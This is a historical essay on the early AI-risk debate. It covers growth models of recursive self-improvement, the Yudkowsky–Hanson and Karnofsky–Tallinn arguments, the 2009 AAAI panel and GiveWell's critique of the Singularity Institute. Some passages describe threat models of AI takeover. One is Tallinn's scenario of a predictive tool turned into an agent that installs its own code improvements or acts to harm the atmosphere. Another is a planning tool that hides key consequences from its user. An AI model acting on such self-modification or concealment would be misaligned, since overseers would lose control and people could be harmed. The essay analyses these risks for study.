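The left side is the speed of improvement. The constant *k* sets the basic pace, and the exponent *a* describes how strongly added intelligence speeds up further progress. Suppose *I* starts at 1 and *k* is 0.1 a year. If *a* is 0.5, then *I* = (1 + 0.05t)² after *t* years. If *a* is 1, growth is exponential and *I* = e^(0.1t). If *a* is 2, then *I* = 1/(1 − 0.1t), and the denominator reaches zero in year ten.

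| Years | a = 0.5 | a = 1 | a = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.10 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| 5 | 1.56 | 1.65 | 2.00 |
| 9 | 2.10 | 2.46 | 10.00 |
| 10 | 2.25 | 2.72 | Infinite |

The last entry means that growth would be so fast by then that something outside the equation, such as a shortage of computers, would have to stop it, since no real system becomes infinitely intelligent. The first row is more worrying in practice, because the three systems are almost identical after a year and someone measuring their progress could not tell which was heading for an explosion.

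The exponent also affects whether a head start shrinks or grows. Suppose a second project begins at 0.9 when the leader is at 1, an 11% lead, and neither can copy the other. With *a* = 0.5 the lead shrinks to 7% after ten years, and with *a* = 1 it stays at 11%. With *a* = 2 the leader's intelligence grows without limit in year ten, when the other project has reached only 9. If the projects can copy each other's ideas, the follower catches up more easily whatever the exponent, which is why Hanson cared so much about copying. Fast growth therefore doesn't by itself imply that one project will dominate, and Yudkowsky's argument needed both claims.

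### A closed team or broad institutions

If Yudkowsky was right on both counts, the outcome would depend on the goals of whichever AI came first. Sharing a powerful design would help less careful rivals as much as careful ones, and nobody could correct a serious mistake after the jump. It would therefore make sense to gather a few exceptionally able people who trusted each other, let them work out the theory before building anything, and keep the dangerous parts private. This reasoning contributed to the field's later habit of withholding research.

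Hanson, by contrast, wrote that someone worried about one competitor dominating should encourage whatever reduces the gaps between competitors. On this view, the leaks and shared standards that a closed team would try to prevent would make the world safer. If many AIs had similar abilities, the outcome would depend less on any one team's care and more on the institutions that already keep powerful competitors in check, such as contracts and antitrust law. Those institutions need the cooperation of governments, companies and many specialists.

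Hanson also disagreed about when to start preparing. He told AI Impacts that if AI could arrive all at once and the average wait was 200 years, it would have about a one in 200 chance of arriving next year, which would be a good reason to prepare immediately. If AI instead needs many small steps and we have taken only some of them, the chance for next year is much lower, and people could wait until they had real designs to study and more resources. He compared early work on AI risk to asking people in the year 1000 to prepare for nuclear war.

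That comparison is unfair to the early researchers, because they had computers and at least a rough idea of the problem. But Hanson was right that they could not yet check their ideas against a working system.

The closed team was also the only one of the two programmes that a charity with three or four staff could hope to carry out. This does not make the argument for it wrong. People who thought the future depended on large institutions had little reason to join the Singularity Institute. The match between the plan and the charity's size is still a reason for suspicion, because the theory gave a tiny group an unusually important role and the group's own members were judging the theory.

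### Keeping goals stable

The main technical question for such a team was how an AI could change itself many times without changing its goals. Yudkowsky first answered the objection that a self-modifying AI would remove any goals its makers gave it. He argued that being able to change a goal does not give an agent a reason to change it. As an example, he said he would not take a pill that made him enjoy murder, because he currently prefers that people stay alive.

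Accidents are harder to rule out. Suppose an AI rewrites itself 10,000 times, and each rewrite has a one in 10,000 chance of damaging its goals. The chance of at least one accident is about 63%. Careful testing would not be enough for a machine that had to stay safe through every rewrite.

Yudkowsky modelled his proposal on computer chip design. Engineers cannot fix a chip with 155 million transistors after selling it, so they prove beforehand that the design is correct. A person guides the proof and a simple program checks every step, which makes a proof of ten billion steps as reliable as one of ten. He suggested that an AI might both guide and check such proofs, and so prove that each new version of itself would keep the old goals. He did not work the idea out in the chapter, and it would not help if the original goals were bad.

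It also runs into a problem in mathematical logic. Before handing over to a successor, an AI would ideally verify that whatever the successor proves is true. If the two use the same axioms, the AI would have to prove that its own system of reasoning proves only true statements. Löb's theorem, from 1955, rules this out for the ordinary formal systems of mathematics. Such a system can prove "if this statement is provable in this system, then it is true" only for statements that it can already prove. An AI that required formal proof could therefore approve a successor that reasoned from weaker axioms, but it would have trouble approving one that used the same axioms.

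This problem suited the Institute because people could work on it with a whiteboard and no AI, but progress was slow. According to Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), the Institute's leaders told Karnofsky that October that they wanted to gather people who could map all the theoretical problems still in the way, and then find the money to pay for the work. Seven years after Yudkowsky drafted the chapter, newcomers still needed a clear list of problems. His next task was to describe a set of open problems in Friendly AI, perhaps on Facebook at first.

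### Decision theory on LessWrong

In 2009 and 2010 Yudkowsky and other members of LessWrong worked on decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose. Philosophers had long argued over Newcomb's problem, in which a very reliable predictor shows you two boxes. One contains $1,000. The other contains $1 million if the predictor expected you to take only that box, and nothing if it expected you to take both. By the time you choose, the predictor has already made its prediction and left.

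Under causal decision theory, a standard account, an agent should choose the action that causes the best results. The choice cannot change what is in the boxes, so the agent should take both and get an extra $1,000. But if the predictor is right 99% of the time, people who take one box receive $990,000 on average, compared with $11,000 for people who take both.

The problem sounds artificial for humans, but a computer program can face something very like it. Anyone with a copy of the program can run it in advance and see what it will do. Two AIs might also read each other's code before deciding whether to cooperate. An AI that followed causal decision theory and expected to meet such predictors would have a reason to replace its own method of choosing. Researchers who wanted an AI to stay stable while it rewrote itself therefore had to find a method that it would keep. (Shulman's vengeful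 agent is a related case, because it gains from changing its goals only if a rival can see them.)

Yudkowsky answered in *Timeless Decision Theory* (2010) that an agent should choose as if it were determining the output of its calculation everywhere that calculation is run. The predictor ran much the same calculation to decide what to put in the box, so the agent should take one box. Other LessWrong members developed several versions of updateless decision theory, in which the agent follows the policy that would have looked best before it learned anything about its situation.

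The two can lead to different choices. Suppose a reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads it pays you $10,000, but only if it predicts that you would have paid $100 on tails. The coin lands on tails and the predictor asks for the $100. The updateless agent pays because, before the toss, a policy of paying was worth $4,950 on average, even though paying seems pointless once the toss is lost.

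The discussions led to a workshop and a mailing list. They were a good use of a scattered group's time, since people could post proposals and find mistakes in them without a salary or a laboratory. The results' relevance to real AI was less clear. One programmer on LessWrong objected that an agent facing an astronomical number of possible actions cannot work out the utility of each and pick the highest. It has to search by rough methods, such as working backwards from the desired result, and these methods determine much of its behaviour. A theory of perfect choice may be useful as a standard, but it does not describe how such an agent behaves.

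### Later evidence on growth

Researchers have since put some numbers to the debate with Hanson. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) model how better AI speeds up the research that produces the next AI. They credit Yudkowsky with popularising the term "recursive self-improvement", and possibly with inventing it. Their key quantity is an elasticity, the exponent *a* in the equation above. It is the percentage by which the rate of improvement rises when the existing level rises by 1%. If outside inputs such as staff and computers stay constant, growth gradually fades when *a* is below one, is exponential when it is exactly one, and accelerates when it is above one.

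In their basic model, the total has two parts. One is the effect of existing discoveries, which can make new ones easier or harder to find. The other is a loop in which better algorithms produce more capable AI, which then finds better algorithms. The strength of this loop is the product of the strengths of its two links. With invented numbers, if the first part is 0.3 and the links are 0.5 and 0.8, the total is 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7, so growth fades even though AI is helping to improve AI. This is why Cunningham and colleagues reject Good's claim that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" cause an explosion.

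Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate that today's AI is below the threshold for self-sustaining growth. Growth would sustain itself if each one-point rise in the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined score for AI performance, made AI research at least 15% more productive. They estimate that the figure has been about 9% since companies launched AI agents that write code. They stress that both numbers are uncertain and think the second has been rising recently, so they do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

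They also expect bottlenecks. Suppose an AI system spends half its computing power on each of two necessary processes, and AI researchers can improve only one of them. Even if they reduced that process's computing needs to zero, the system would become only twice as efficient. Progress could therefore come in spurts that stop when the unimproved process uses most of the computing power. Hanson's thousands of small improvements would have much the same effect.

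*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) takes up a question similar to the one raised by Yudkowsky's reactor comparison. Its model has a "reproduction number" that compares how strongly AI feeds back into AI research with the growing difficulty of further progress. When this number is above one, improvements compound from one generation of systems to the next. A system can cross this threshold before anyone sees progress accelerate, just as the three curves in the table look the same after a year. Rapid progress can also happen below the threshold, so speed alone would not settle the debate.

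The evidence so far favours Hanson on whether one small project could win. The leading developers are companies whose staff grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025, according to one estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite. Another estimate is that OpenAI used about 90% of its research computing in 2024 for experiments and 10% for final training runs. A few people with a brilliant idea could not pay for that much staff and computing. But Yudkowsky's claim was about what happens after AI passes a threshold, which it has apparently not yet done, and a large company could still pull far ahead.

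Hanson's predictions about timing have held up less well. In 2019 he told AI Impacts that human-level AI was probably at least a century away and that the AI boom then under way looked much like earlier ones. In 2026 economists were estimating how much AI speeds up AI research and how close that speedup was to sustaining itself.

### What machine learning changed

In their 2008 arguments, neither Omohundro nor Yudkowsky foresaw how researchers would build the most capable AI systems. Omohundro expected advanced AIs of any design to end up with explicit utility functions. Yudkowsky likened the early hope that a layered neural network would turn out to be intelligent to alchemy, and he wanted designers to understand their system well enough to prove things about it. Today's leading systems are neural networks that learn from enormous amounts of data, and their abilities are stored in numbers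 that no programmer chose. Nobody can point to where such a system's goal is, so it is hard to prove that the system will keep it.

Language models were a particular surprise. A developer trains one to predict the next word in a large collection of text, and the same model can then answer questions, write code or hold a conversation. Burden and colleagues called these models the first to approach true general-purpose systems, but also wrote in 2023 that the models were only completing text and had no intentions. That was a fair reason to doubt that Omohundro's drives applied to them, but it applies less well to the coding agents developers have since built, which pursue a task over many steps.

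Yudkowsky also underestimated hardware. He doubted that a thousand times as much computing power would produce anything like a thousand times as much intelligence, and he took the small difference between human and chimpanzee brains as a sign that software mattered more. He may be right about the proportion, but larger computers did a great deal to make neural networks work, and Cunningham and colleagues note that even progress in algorithms has depended on having more computing power. The importance of hardware weakened the case for a small team, since a few gifted theorists cannot make up for the lack of a data centre.

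He did describe one danger that applies well to machine learning. He wrote that researchers might arrive at AI by accumulating methods that work, without deeply understanding why they work, and still feel sure that the result would be friendly. His story about the tanks illustrates a similar problem. Researchers can test for that kind of failure by checking whether a trained system still behaves well in unfamiliar conditions, but in 2008 the Institute had no system worth testing this way.

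## How outsiders judged the work, and what isolation was like

The Singularity Institute had no working system to show, so outsiders had to judge it by its arguments and its people. Most AI researchers paid little attention to either. GiveWell looked closely at both and in 2012 declined to recommend the Institute to donors. The subject sounded crazy to ordinary people, which made even the Institute's staff cautious about what they published.

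### The AAAI panel

In 2008 Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher, was president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a leading society of AI researchers. He set up a Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures and led it with Bart Selman, a computer scientist at Cornell. The panel had 25 members, including Horvitz and Selman. Several members, such as Tom Mitchell, Andrew Ng and Sebastian Thrun, were among the best-known people in the field. After months of email and phone calls, 19 of the members met at Asilomar, on the Californian coast, on 21 and 22 February 2009.

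AAAI asked the panel to consider whether computers might match or surpass human intelligence, and to respond to fears that people would lose control of them. It cited Good and Vinge, the same two writers the Singularity Institute started from, but nobody from the Institute or FHI was on the panel. In *More on the AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, Wallach and Allen (2009) found it interesting that no one from machine ethics had been at the meeting either. They had just written an Oxford University Press book on how to build machines that act morally. AAAI had apparently chosen people from its own field, and left out respectable academics as well as the Singularity Institute.

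*AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Horvitz and Selman, 2009) reported that the panel was sceptical overall about an intelligence explosion, a "coming singularity" and any large-scale loss of control. The subgroup that discussed these fears suggested telling the public how unlikely the radical outcomes were and explaining why scientists felt comfortable. Its members also wanted more research on how to understand and verify everything a complex system might do. Yudkowsky wanted much the same research, because he feared worse outcomes. Some panelists thought researchers should define "intelligence explosion" better and work out how likely its different versions were.

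The other two subgroups dealt with nearer-term problems. They discussed computer viruses that might one day learn about their victims, who would be liable for an autonomous system's costly mistake, and how a machine could explain its reasoning or hand control back to a person.

Horvitz and Selman gave no argument for the panel's scepticism in this interim report. They came closest when they compared their meeting with the biologists' 1975 meeting at Asilomar, held soon after a moratorium on some genetic engineering. The biologists were dealing with a sudden and fast-moving discovery, whereas AI researchers openly called their own progress somewhat disappointing. That was a good reason to think an explosion was not close, but it has little bearing on what would happen once machines could do AI research themselves, which was Good's question. For examples of catastrophic views, Horvitz and Selman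 pointed to novels and films about robots out of control. They did not mention Yudkowsky's chapter or anything by Bostrom. The interim report, which a Springer collection on the singularity reprinted in 2012, seems to have been the panel's final statement.

The members disagreed more than the summary suggests. David McAllester chaired the subgroup on the pace of AI and its control. *The Singularity* (2009), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, reports that he told its writer computers would definitely outthink humans eventually and could do so within a couple of decades. This forecast does not commit him to an explosion or a disaster, but it is much shorter than the word "comfort" would lead a reader to expect.

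The public got a more alarming version that July from The New York Times' *Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man* (2009), which opened with a robot that recharges itself, unstoppable computer viruses and military drones. Horvitz told the newspaper that technologists were "replacing religion", and Strudelkugel highlighted the remark in a post of the same title on the technology site Slashdot. Treating belief in a singularity as a new faith could make it seem unnecessary to give its believers a detailed answer.

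The community and outsiders paid little attention to each other. When somebody eventually posted the panel's conclusions on LessWrong, he wondered how its users had missed them at the time. He had learned about the report from another website, and had found nothing by the panel that justified its position.

In *Intelligence Explosion*, a talk he gave some years later, Selman recalled that the panelists had found warnings about AI risk from outside the field too alarmist and perhaps "over-hyped". He thought a good fraction of AI researchers had changed their minds within five years, mainly because machine perception was finally starting to work. Horvitz started a long-term series of studies in 2014 and traced it back to the panel in *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence* (2014).

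AAAI returned to the subject in 2025 with a panel on the future of AI research. At least seven members of the 2008–09 panel served again, including Horvitz and Selman (AAAI 2025). This time AGI was an official topic, and Stuart Russell was a member.

### The textbook and a few academic friends

Russell had already given Friendly AI its most respectable early mention. In December 2009, four months after the panel's interim report, he and Peter Norvig published the third edition of their textbook, *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*. They cited Yudkowsky's chapter from *Global Catastrophic Risks* in a section near the end on the ethics and risks of AI. They explained his view that designers should build in friendliness from the start, but allow for flaws in their designs and for changes in the system as it learns. They treated this as a problem of designing checks and balances, and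 of giving a system goals that stay friendly as it changes.

In this short passage of a book of more than a thousand pages, Russell and Norvig presented the work of Yudkowsky, who had no degree, to a very large number of students. They may not have endorsed his ideas, but they had read his work and thought it worth summarising, which shows that not all prominent AI researchers shared the panel's attitude.

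Around the end of 2011, a commenter on LessWrong told the Institute that essentially no academics believed it was doing high-quality research. Yudkowsky had recently said that Friendly AI mostly required a rigorous understanding of AGI. If so, the commenter argued, machine-learning researchers should be able to recognise good work on it.

Shulman replied by citing exceptions. The philosopher David Chalmers had called the Institute's decision theory a major advance, though he was frustrated that the Institute had not done more to explain it to other philosophers. Bostrom, Omohundro and the economist James Miller had said that the Institute's work helped theirs. A philosopher at Purdue had discussed *Creating Friendly AI* at length in his dissertation, alongside John Stuart Mill and John Rawls. Shulman admitted that these people were a minority and that the Institute had no PhDs on its staff.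 He blamed this mainly on trouble with recruiting and the Institute's secrecy about work that might help someone build an AGI.

Most of his examples are philosophers or people already connected with the Institute, so they do not quite answer a question about machine learning. The Institute did have some admirers who built AI. According to Jaan Tallinn, who was by then a donor, Moshe Looks, who worked on AGI at Google, told FHI's conference in January 2011 that AI developers should listen to Yudkowsky, however annoying it was to admit that he was right. A LessWrong member who read a discussion between Muehlhauser and another AGI researcher, Pei Wang, thought that Wang was trying to be polite to people he considered crackpots.

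### In ordinary company

Yudkowsky described the social side of isolation in "Lonely Dissent", a December 2007 essay on the blog Overcoming Bias. He argued that joining a rebellion is easy compared with being the first to disagree, because other rebels provide company. He compared ordinary rebellion to wearing black to school, and lonely dissent to wearing a clown suit there. His example was cryonics rather than AI, and he was describing a general fear more than his own life. He was also hardly isolated when he wrote the essay, since many of the blog's readers agreed with him.

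Muehlhauser's comments show more directly how this fear affected the Institute. In the same discussion where Shulman defended the Institute's research, Wei Dai, a LessWrong member who knew a lot about cryptography, urged Muehlhauser to publish more of its strategic thinking. Muehlhauser thought some of the feedback would be useful, but he expected readers without the background to penalise him for sounding crazy. This already happened when he explained AGI to people who believed that minds could not be physical. He compared himself to the cartoonist Scott Adams, who found that one unpopular blog post could turn people against his comic strip even if nine others were popular.

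Someone then pointed out that FHI's staff sat around a whiteboard trying out weird ideas for keeping an AI contained. Muehlhauser said this changed his attitude a bit. But he thought FHI's core researchers were unlikely to react to such ideas the way Adams's readers did to an unpopular post.

Bostrom and Sandberg seem to have had an easier time at Oxford, judging by what they told Ough nearly twenty years later. When Sandberg arrived in 2006, both men lodged with Derek Parfit, one of the most influential moral philosophers alive, so they were not outcasts, even if they worked on strange subjects. But an academic from another department told Ough that, as far as he could tell, the university's philosophers did not have much regard for FHI. Bostrom thought the faculty was used to hiring someone to teach ancient philosophy for forty years and then hiring a replacement, which hardly suited an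 institute that kept changing its questions.

People building AGI had peers. Legg was one of these builders when he told Yudkowsky in 2008 that the Institute was one small group among many. The few people who both wanted to build AGI and feared it could talk to either side, but they had fewer peers who shared both views.

Outsiders became more polite about the work before they took an interest in it. A machine-learning researcher recalls telling strangers at conferences, around 2016, that he was trying to stop AI from taking over the world and killing everyone. They would say "that's cool" and describe their own work on computer vision, without offering any serious criticism. He felt that they were treating him like a member of a cult whose beliefs they did not want to hear about.

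### GiveWell's first impressions

GiveWell criticised the Singularity Institute seriously, which the AI profession had not done. GiveWell looked for charities that could show donors good evidence of their results, mostly in areas such as health in poor countries. Several of its followers read LessWrong and kept asking about the Institute, and Karnofsky replied briefly in GiveWell's *Singularity Summit* (2010). He believed that AI carried enormous risks and benefits, and thought it a shame that many people laughed off the subject, but he did not think the Institute was a strong opportunity for a donor to do good.

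Readers argued in the comments about whether the size of the stakes should settle the matter. Nick Beckstead, then a philosophy student, compared giving to voting. A voter in an American swing state might have a one in 10 million chance of deciding a presidential election, yet nobody calls voting foolish. Suppose a donation had the same chance of cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point. With about seven billion people alive, that cut would save an expected 70 million lives, so the donation would save an expected seven. Counting future generations would make the number far larger.

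Karnofsky replied that low probabilities alone did not bother him. He would pay to avert a one-in-a-billion chance of a billion deaths if he trusted the figures. But he had no idea how likely the Institute was to succeed, and could not comfortably say that the chance was above any threshold, however low. He considered this a case of "Pascal's Mugging", Yudkowsky's name for a puzzle in which a stranger threatens an absurdly large harm unless you hand over a few dollars. If you multiply the harm by any probability you can honestly assign, you seem obliged to pay, but paying is plainly a mistake.

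Beckstead thought that a person could be unsure of an exact probability and still be confident that it was at least one in a million. This is true of many ordinary risks. Whether it was true of the Institute depended on the quality of its plan and staff, which Karnofsky asked about in February 2011.

### The 2011 interview

In the interview, Karnofsky agreed with the Institute's staff that an unfriendly AI was an existential risk and that building a friendly one first would do an astronomical amount of good. But his intuition was that the Institute's particular work would not help to bring this about. He did not trust that intuition much, because he knew little about AI, so he looked at what better-informed people did. The famous ones mostly ignored the Institute, and the ones he knew personally disagreed with it for the same reasons he did.

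He also wanted to see the staff succeed at something many people had tried and few had managed. Patents, commercial products or respected publications would have counted, though he was doubtful about publications in philosophy. He thought that if the staff had rare insights into intelligence, they should be able to produce a better program for translation or speech recognition along the way. This would bring in money and test whether the insights were real.

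The staff agreed that they needed better publications and more prestigious supporters. They said they had changed direction several times, and that Flare, for example, a programming language Yudkowsky had abandoned, might otherwise have become impressive. They disagreed with Karnofsky about commercial products, because knowledge useful for building AGI might help someone else build an unfriendly one. He was sceptical that this risk outweighed the benefits. His request was reasonable for an evaluator who could not judge the research, but the group could be right about the danger of AI even if it could not make a good translation program.

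Both sides rejected the argument that even a tiny chance of success justified a donation. The staff said that other people sometimes made this argument on their behalf.

Karnofsky had told the Institute's staff that he was deciding whether to rate it a "hold" or a "sell", as if it were a share. A hold would mean that existing donors should keep giving but new ones should not start. The staff named Tallinn as one of their two most impressive supporters, and said he had spent several days going round the Bay Area looking for a good rebuttal to their ideas without finding one. Karnofsky decided that his best next step was to talk to Tallinn.

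### An argument about Google Maps

Karnofsky called Tallinn on 10 May 2011. Dario Amodei, a scientist who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, joined the call. Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) published an edited record of the call and the emails that followed.

Tallinn thought the Institute's most important contribution, by far, was pointing out the problem. He put the chance of an AGI disaster killing us at a double-digit percentage, and said this gave him the attitude of someone with a terminal illness, who looks for a cure without asking whether the research will also produce something to sell. He also compared the situation to defusing a bomb.

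Amodei doubted the bomb comparison. There might be no bomb, he said, or it might look so different from what they imagined that trying to defuse it would set it off. He thought the ideas of "friendly" and "unfriendly" AI were so vague that they would most likely not apply to what actually happened. Karnofsky thought that developing a theory of Friendly AI in 2011 was like trying to design Facebook before the Internet was in use.

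He then asked why an AGI would need to act at all. A computer might calculate what would happen if people took various actions, and report the results. His example was Google Maps, which scores many possible routes and displays the best one, but does not drive the car. He wrote this out as a short program that goes through a list of possible actions, predicts the outcome of each from a fixed set of data, scores the outcomes according to what the user wants, and displays the action with the highest score. He asked Tallinn which of these steps was dangerous.

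Tallinn had not considered such a system before, and thanked him for proposing it. After some thought, he replied that if the prediction step was good enough to predict everything that mattered, a few more lines of code would turn the whole system into an agent. A "master" program could repeatedly query it for which data to send over the internet to reduce the oxygen in the atmosphere, and then send the data. The program could also query it for improvements to its own code and install them. Competing groups would have strong reasons to build such agents, since waiting for a person to read each answer slows a system down.

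Karnofsky mostly accepted that adding such a program would be easy. He also thought his system would be enormously dangerous in the wrong hands, because its owner could use it to design superweapons. But he thought a greedy owner would ignore research on friendliness, and a well-meaning one who accepted checks from other people would not need it. He therefore believed the Institute was working on the wrong kind of safety.

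They also disagreed about how anyone would build such a thing. Karnofsky thought programmers would first have to understand general intelligence and write it down as an algorithm. He accepted that a program could in theory learn chess by trial and error, but observed that the best chess programs of the time came from people who had found the right algorithm themselves. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero, which learned by playing against itself from only the rules, beat the best of those programs. The language models of the 2020s also learned from data, and their designers did not have to formalise intelligence first.

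### "Thoughts on the Singularity Institute"

By May 2012 Karnofsky had talked to many more of the Institute's supporters and critics, and no longer treated his objections as a layman's misunderstandings. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, he explained why GiveWell would not recommend the Institute. He posted the essay only on LessWrong, where he expected everyone interested to see it.

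One of Karnofsky's objections was that an AGI built to be friendly would still be extremely dangerous. Even if the Institute had a formal argument for its design, and 100 of the world's most intelligent and relevantly experienced people had checked it, he put the chance of disaster from switching the machine on above 90%. He quoted Wei Dai's point that cryptographers regularly prove a system secure, then discover a mistake in the proof or find that they defined "secure" wrongly. Cryptographers have had decades to improve their methods, but the makers of an all-powerful AI might get only one attempt. Karnofsky added that the machine could have the right goals but a wrong model of the world. Yudkowsky had proposed relying on proof because testing was not enough, but Karnofsky replied that a proof would still need to be combined with testing.

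His best-known objection was the one he had worked out with Tallinn, which he now based on a distinction between "tool" AI and "agent" AI. Both calculate which action would most increase some quantity. An agent then carries out that action, whereas a tool shows its user the action, its likely consequences and the alternatives. He thought practically all existing software could run as a tool, so people should picture AGI as a tool by default. A tool might even be clever enough to help people work out how to make a safe agent, which would make earlier theories of friendliness useless.

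He complained that the Institute assumed an AGI would be an agent. When he asked for an argument, people referred him to Omohundro's paper on AI drives, but Omohundro had defined an AI as a system that has goals and acts in the world to achieve them. His criticism was fair, because defining AI this way doesn't show that people will build such systems. The closest he had found to an answer was a blog post by Yudkowsky, who argued that even a machine that only answers questions needs goals to decide how to think. In the comments, Legg seemed to have something like a tool in mind, but the discussion had ended without a conclusion.

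Karnofsky also thought the Institute's story depended on too many specific events. AI might improve gradually, and people might use the intermediate systems to prepare for the later ones. Or programmers might find that making a system intelligent and making it helpful were the same job, as they seemed to be with Siri, Apple's voice assistant. He thought there was an over 90% chance that the distinction between friendly and unfriendly goals would turn out to be irrelevant or meaningless. He concluded that the Institute's work would most likely have no effect, and that if it had one, it would probably make extinction more likely by encouraging people to build agents.

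These percentages were only Karnofsky's impressions, and he admitted that he had no tight argument for the first one. He thought the Institute's arguments were too vague to refute, so he did not claim to have refuted them. He also said he would have found the case strong if the only objections had been the familiar ones, such as that AGI might be far away or less powerful than the Institute expected.

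The rest of the essay was about the organisation. Karnofsky had seen no statement from Thiel or Kurzweil endorsing its specific views, and he suspected from their talks at the Summit that both disagreed. Its staff seemed to believe they were unusually rational, but he saw no achievements that supported this. He had read most of the Sequences and enjoyed them, but compared them to essays about basketball, which do not prove that the writer can play. He worried that people who thought themselves more rational than their critics would respond to an unpersuasive argument by blaming the critics' reasoning instead of improving the argument. The staff also spent much of their time on blog posts and rationality training. The 2009 theft had cost the organisation 22% of that year's budget, which he called a major failure of hiring or of internal controls.

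Karnofsky thought existential risk was a promising cause, and suggested that donors who cared about it put their money in a fund until better organisations appeared. He promised to read up to 50,000 words of official reply. (He later came to direct large grants to AI safety, including to the Institute itself.)

### The replies

Muehlhauser, who had seen a draft, told Karnofsky that the complaints were generally either correct, especially those about the Institute's past competence, or incorrect but not yet answered in clear writing. He put the complaint about tool AI in the second group.

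Yudkowsky answered that point on 12 June in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*, where he first thanked Karnofsky for the "rare gift" of detailed and well-meant criticism. He thought that a system which only proposed plans would have safety problems of its own. He defended the Institute's silence on the subject by arguing that people had suggested a great many ways to make AI safe, and that hardly any of the well-known writers on advanced AI had suggested this one. He wanted specialists in Friendly AI to study such proposals.

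A planning tool is less simple than it looks, because the user may be unable to check its plans. A user can check a driving route on a map and knows what a good one looks like. But a superhuman plan to cure a disease might have millions of steps, and the program would have to select which consequences to show. If it left out an important one, the person who approved the plan would be no safer than if the machine had acted on its own.

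Muehlhauser published a longer reply on 10 July. He later added that people had understandably come to believe the Institute only wanted to build a self-improving agent, when this was one of several approaches. He also argued that the objection about the danger of a friendly agent depended on the objection about tools. This seems right, because the danger counts against working on such an agent only if something safer is available.

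Karnofsky was not persuaded. He complained that Muehlhauser had shown how much good dealing well with AI risk would do, but not how likely a donor's money was to help. He also insisted on comparing the Institute with every charity that asks for money, not only those working on existential risk. He suspected that these disagreements came from deep differences in worldview.

Karnofsky and Tallinn were each partly right about tools and agents. The leading AI systems of the early 2020s mostly answered questions, much as Karnofsky expected. In 2023 one member of the Effective Altruism Forum, surprised that such general systems could have so little agency, judged that both sides had been fairly wrong. Developers have since put language models into programs that let them take a series of actions, which is close to the loop Tallinn described.

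### The reforms

In a comment on Karnofsky's essay, Muehlhauser listed what had changed since September 2011, when the Institute hired him and Louie Helm, its director of development. These are some of the main changes:

| Before September 2011 | By May 2012 |
|---|---|
| No donor database, or a broken one | A full database |
| No strategic plan | A plan that the board had approved |
| Little news about the Institute's work | Monthly progress reports |
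| No list of its research problems | A long list with references |
| Little supervision of staff | Regular meetings and shared work logs |
| Almost no tracking of what big projects cost | Detailed tracking where possible |
| Too little checking to notice a large theft | Three or four people checking the bank accounts |
| Beginners had to read the Sequences or an academic chapter | A plain introduction in several languages |

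He also expected the Institute to publish more peer-reviewed papers in 2012 than in all its earlier years combined, and had hired the philosopher Rachael Briggs to explain timeless decision theory in a form that other philosophers would read. He said the list showed only that the Institute was "finally reaching a 'basic' level of organizational function".

Muehlhauser credited Amy Willey with earlier improvements such as monthly board meetings and financial reports. Yudkowsky replied that all of these changes had required more money than the Institute received in previous years. Muehlhauser publicly disagreed with Yudkowsky, his chief researcher. The list of research problems had taken him 16 hours, and many of the other reforms came straight out of *Nonprofit Kit for Dummies*. When he phoned the Institute's advisers, most said nobody there had ever asked for their advice. When he first arrived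 as an intern, he had felt uncomfortable asking people to donate, and he knew others felt the same way.

Yudkowsky clarified that he had known he could not run an organisation, and that the people he hoped would do it had not succeeded either. He said donations had kept the Institute going until it could take a chance on someone like Muehlhauser. This is a good defence of the early donors, but not of the Institute's management.

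Others were kinder. A commenter with experience of several small charities said that they commonly took years to make such obvious changes, and that everyone felt stupid afterwards. A former colleague remembered that while Salamon ran the fellows programme, she had read beginners' books on managing people and being productive, though not on running a charity. She had also looked for advice, mostly from people she already knew. A small group with few outside contacts could easily fail to find out what it was doing wrong.

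By October 2013 the Institute looked more like a research organisation. Yudkowsky told Karnofsky, in the conversation that Open Philanthropy published, that Muehlhauser and two colleagues were running administration and organising workshops. Paul Christiano, a young theorist, was developing a mathematical result from one of the workshops.

### Why so few people were persuaded

GiveWell's refusal came mainly from Karnofsky's doubts about the Institute's plan and people. The strangeness of the subject had little to do with it, since he already accepted that AI could be an existential risk. Muehlhauser agreed with much of his criticism of the people. Clearer writing would also have helped, because Karnofsky spent more than a year looking for answers that the Institute had not written down. Muehlhauser later wrote some of the missing documents in less than a week each.

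Better writing would probably have helped less with AI researchers. As far as their report shows, the panelists at Asilomar had not considered the Institute's arguments, so they did not reject them for being badly written. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) was clear and sold well, but the machine-learning researcher who felt like a cult member recalls that many of his colleagues dismissed it as philosophy. Some of them also dismissed Russell when he began to speak publicly about the risk in 2013, because they associated him with an older style of AI. These habits of the discipline kept researchers from considering good arguments as well as bad ones.

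Selman's explanation for the later change is that AI researchers became more concerned when their own systems started to work. This suggests that in 2009 they had mainly thought the problem was far away. They had some grounds for thinking so, and a busy scientist can reasonably leave a distant problem to someone else. That is a reason for few people to work on the problem, but it does not show that those few were wrong.

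Neglect is therefore weak evidence for or against the arguments. Tallinn's failure to find a rebuttal is weak evidence for the same reason. Most of the people he asked had probably never thought about the question for long. The first new objection that gave him real trouble came from Karnofsky, who had spent months on the question.

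## Alliances with AI developers, donors and effective altruists

The few people who took the Singularity Institute's arguments seriously included some who were trying to build AGI, some who had made fortunes in technology, and some who were working out how to do the most good with an ordinary salary. They all dealt with the Institute or FHI between 2007 and 2012, and several later founded or funded the companies that now lead AI development.

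### Ben Goertzel and OpenCog

Goertzel was building AGI before the Institute existed. His company Webmind had more than 120 employees, according to Lifeboat Foundation's *Dr. Ben Goertzel*, a biography from his time as the Institute's director of research. Yudkowsky visited Webmind in New York in 2000. In *Why “Everyone Dies” Gets AGI All Wrong*, a 2025 reply to a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, Goertzel recalls that Yudkowsky wanted the company to stop, or at least to think hard about safety. Yudkowsky also showed him Flare, the language he was designing to build his own AGI.

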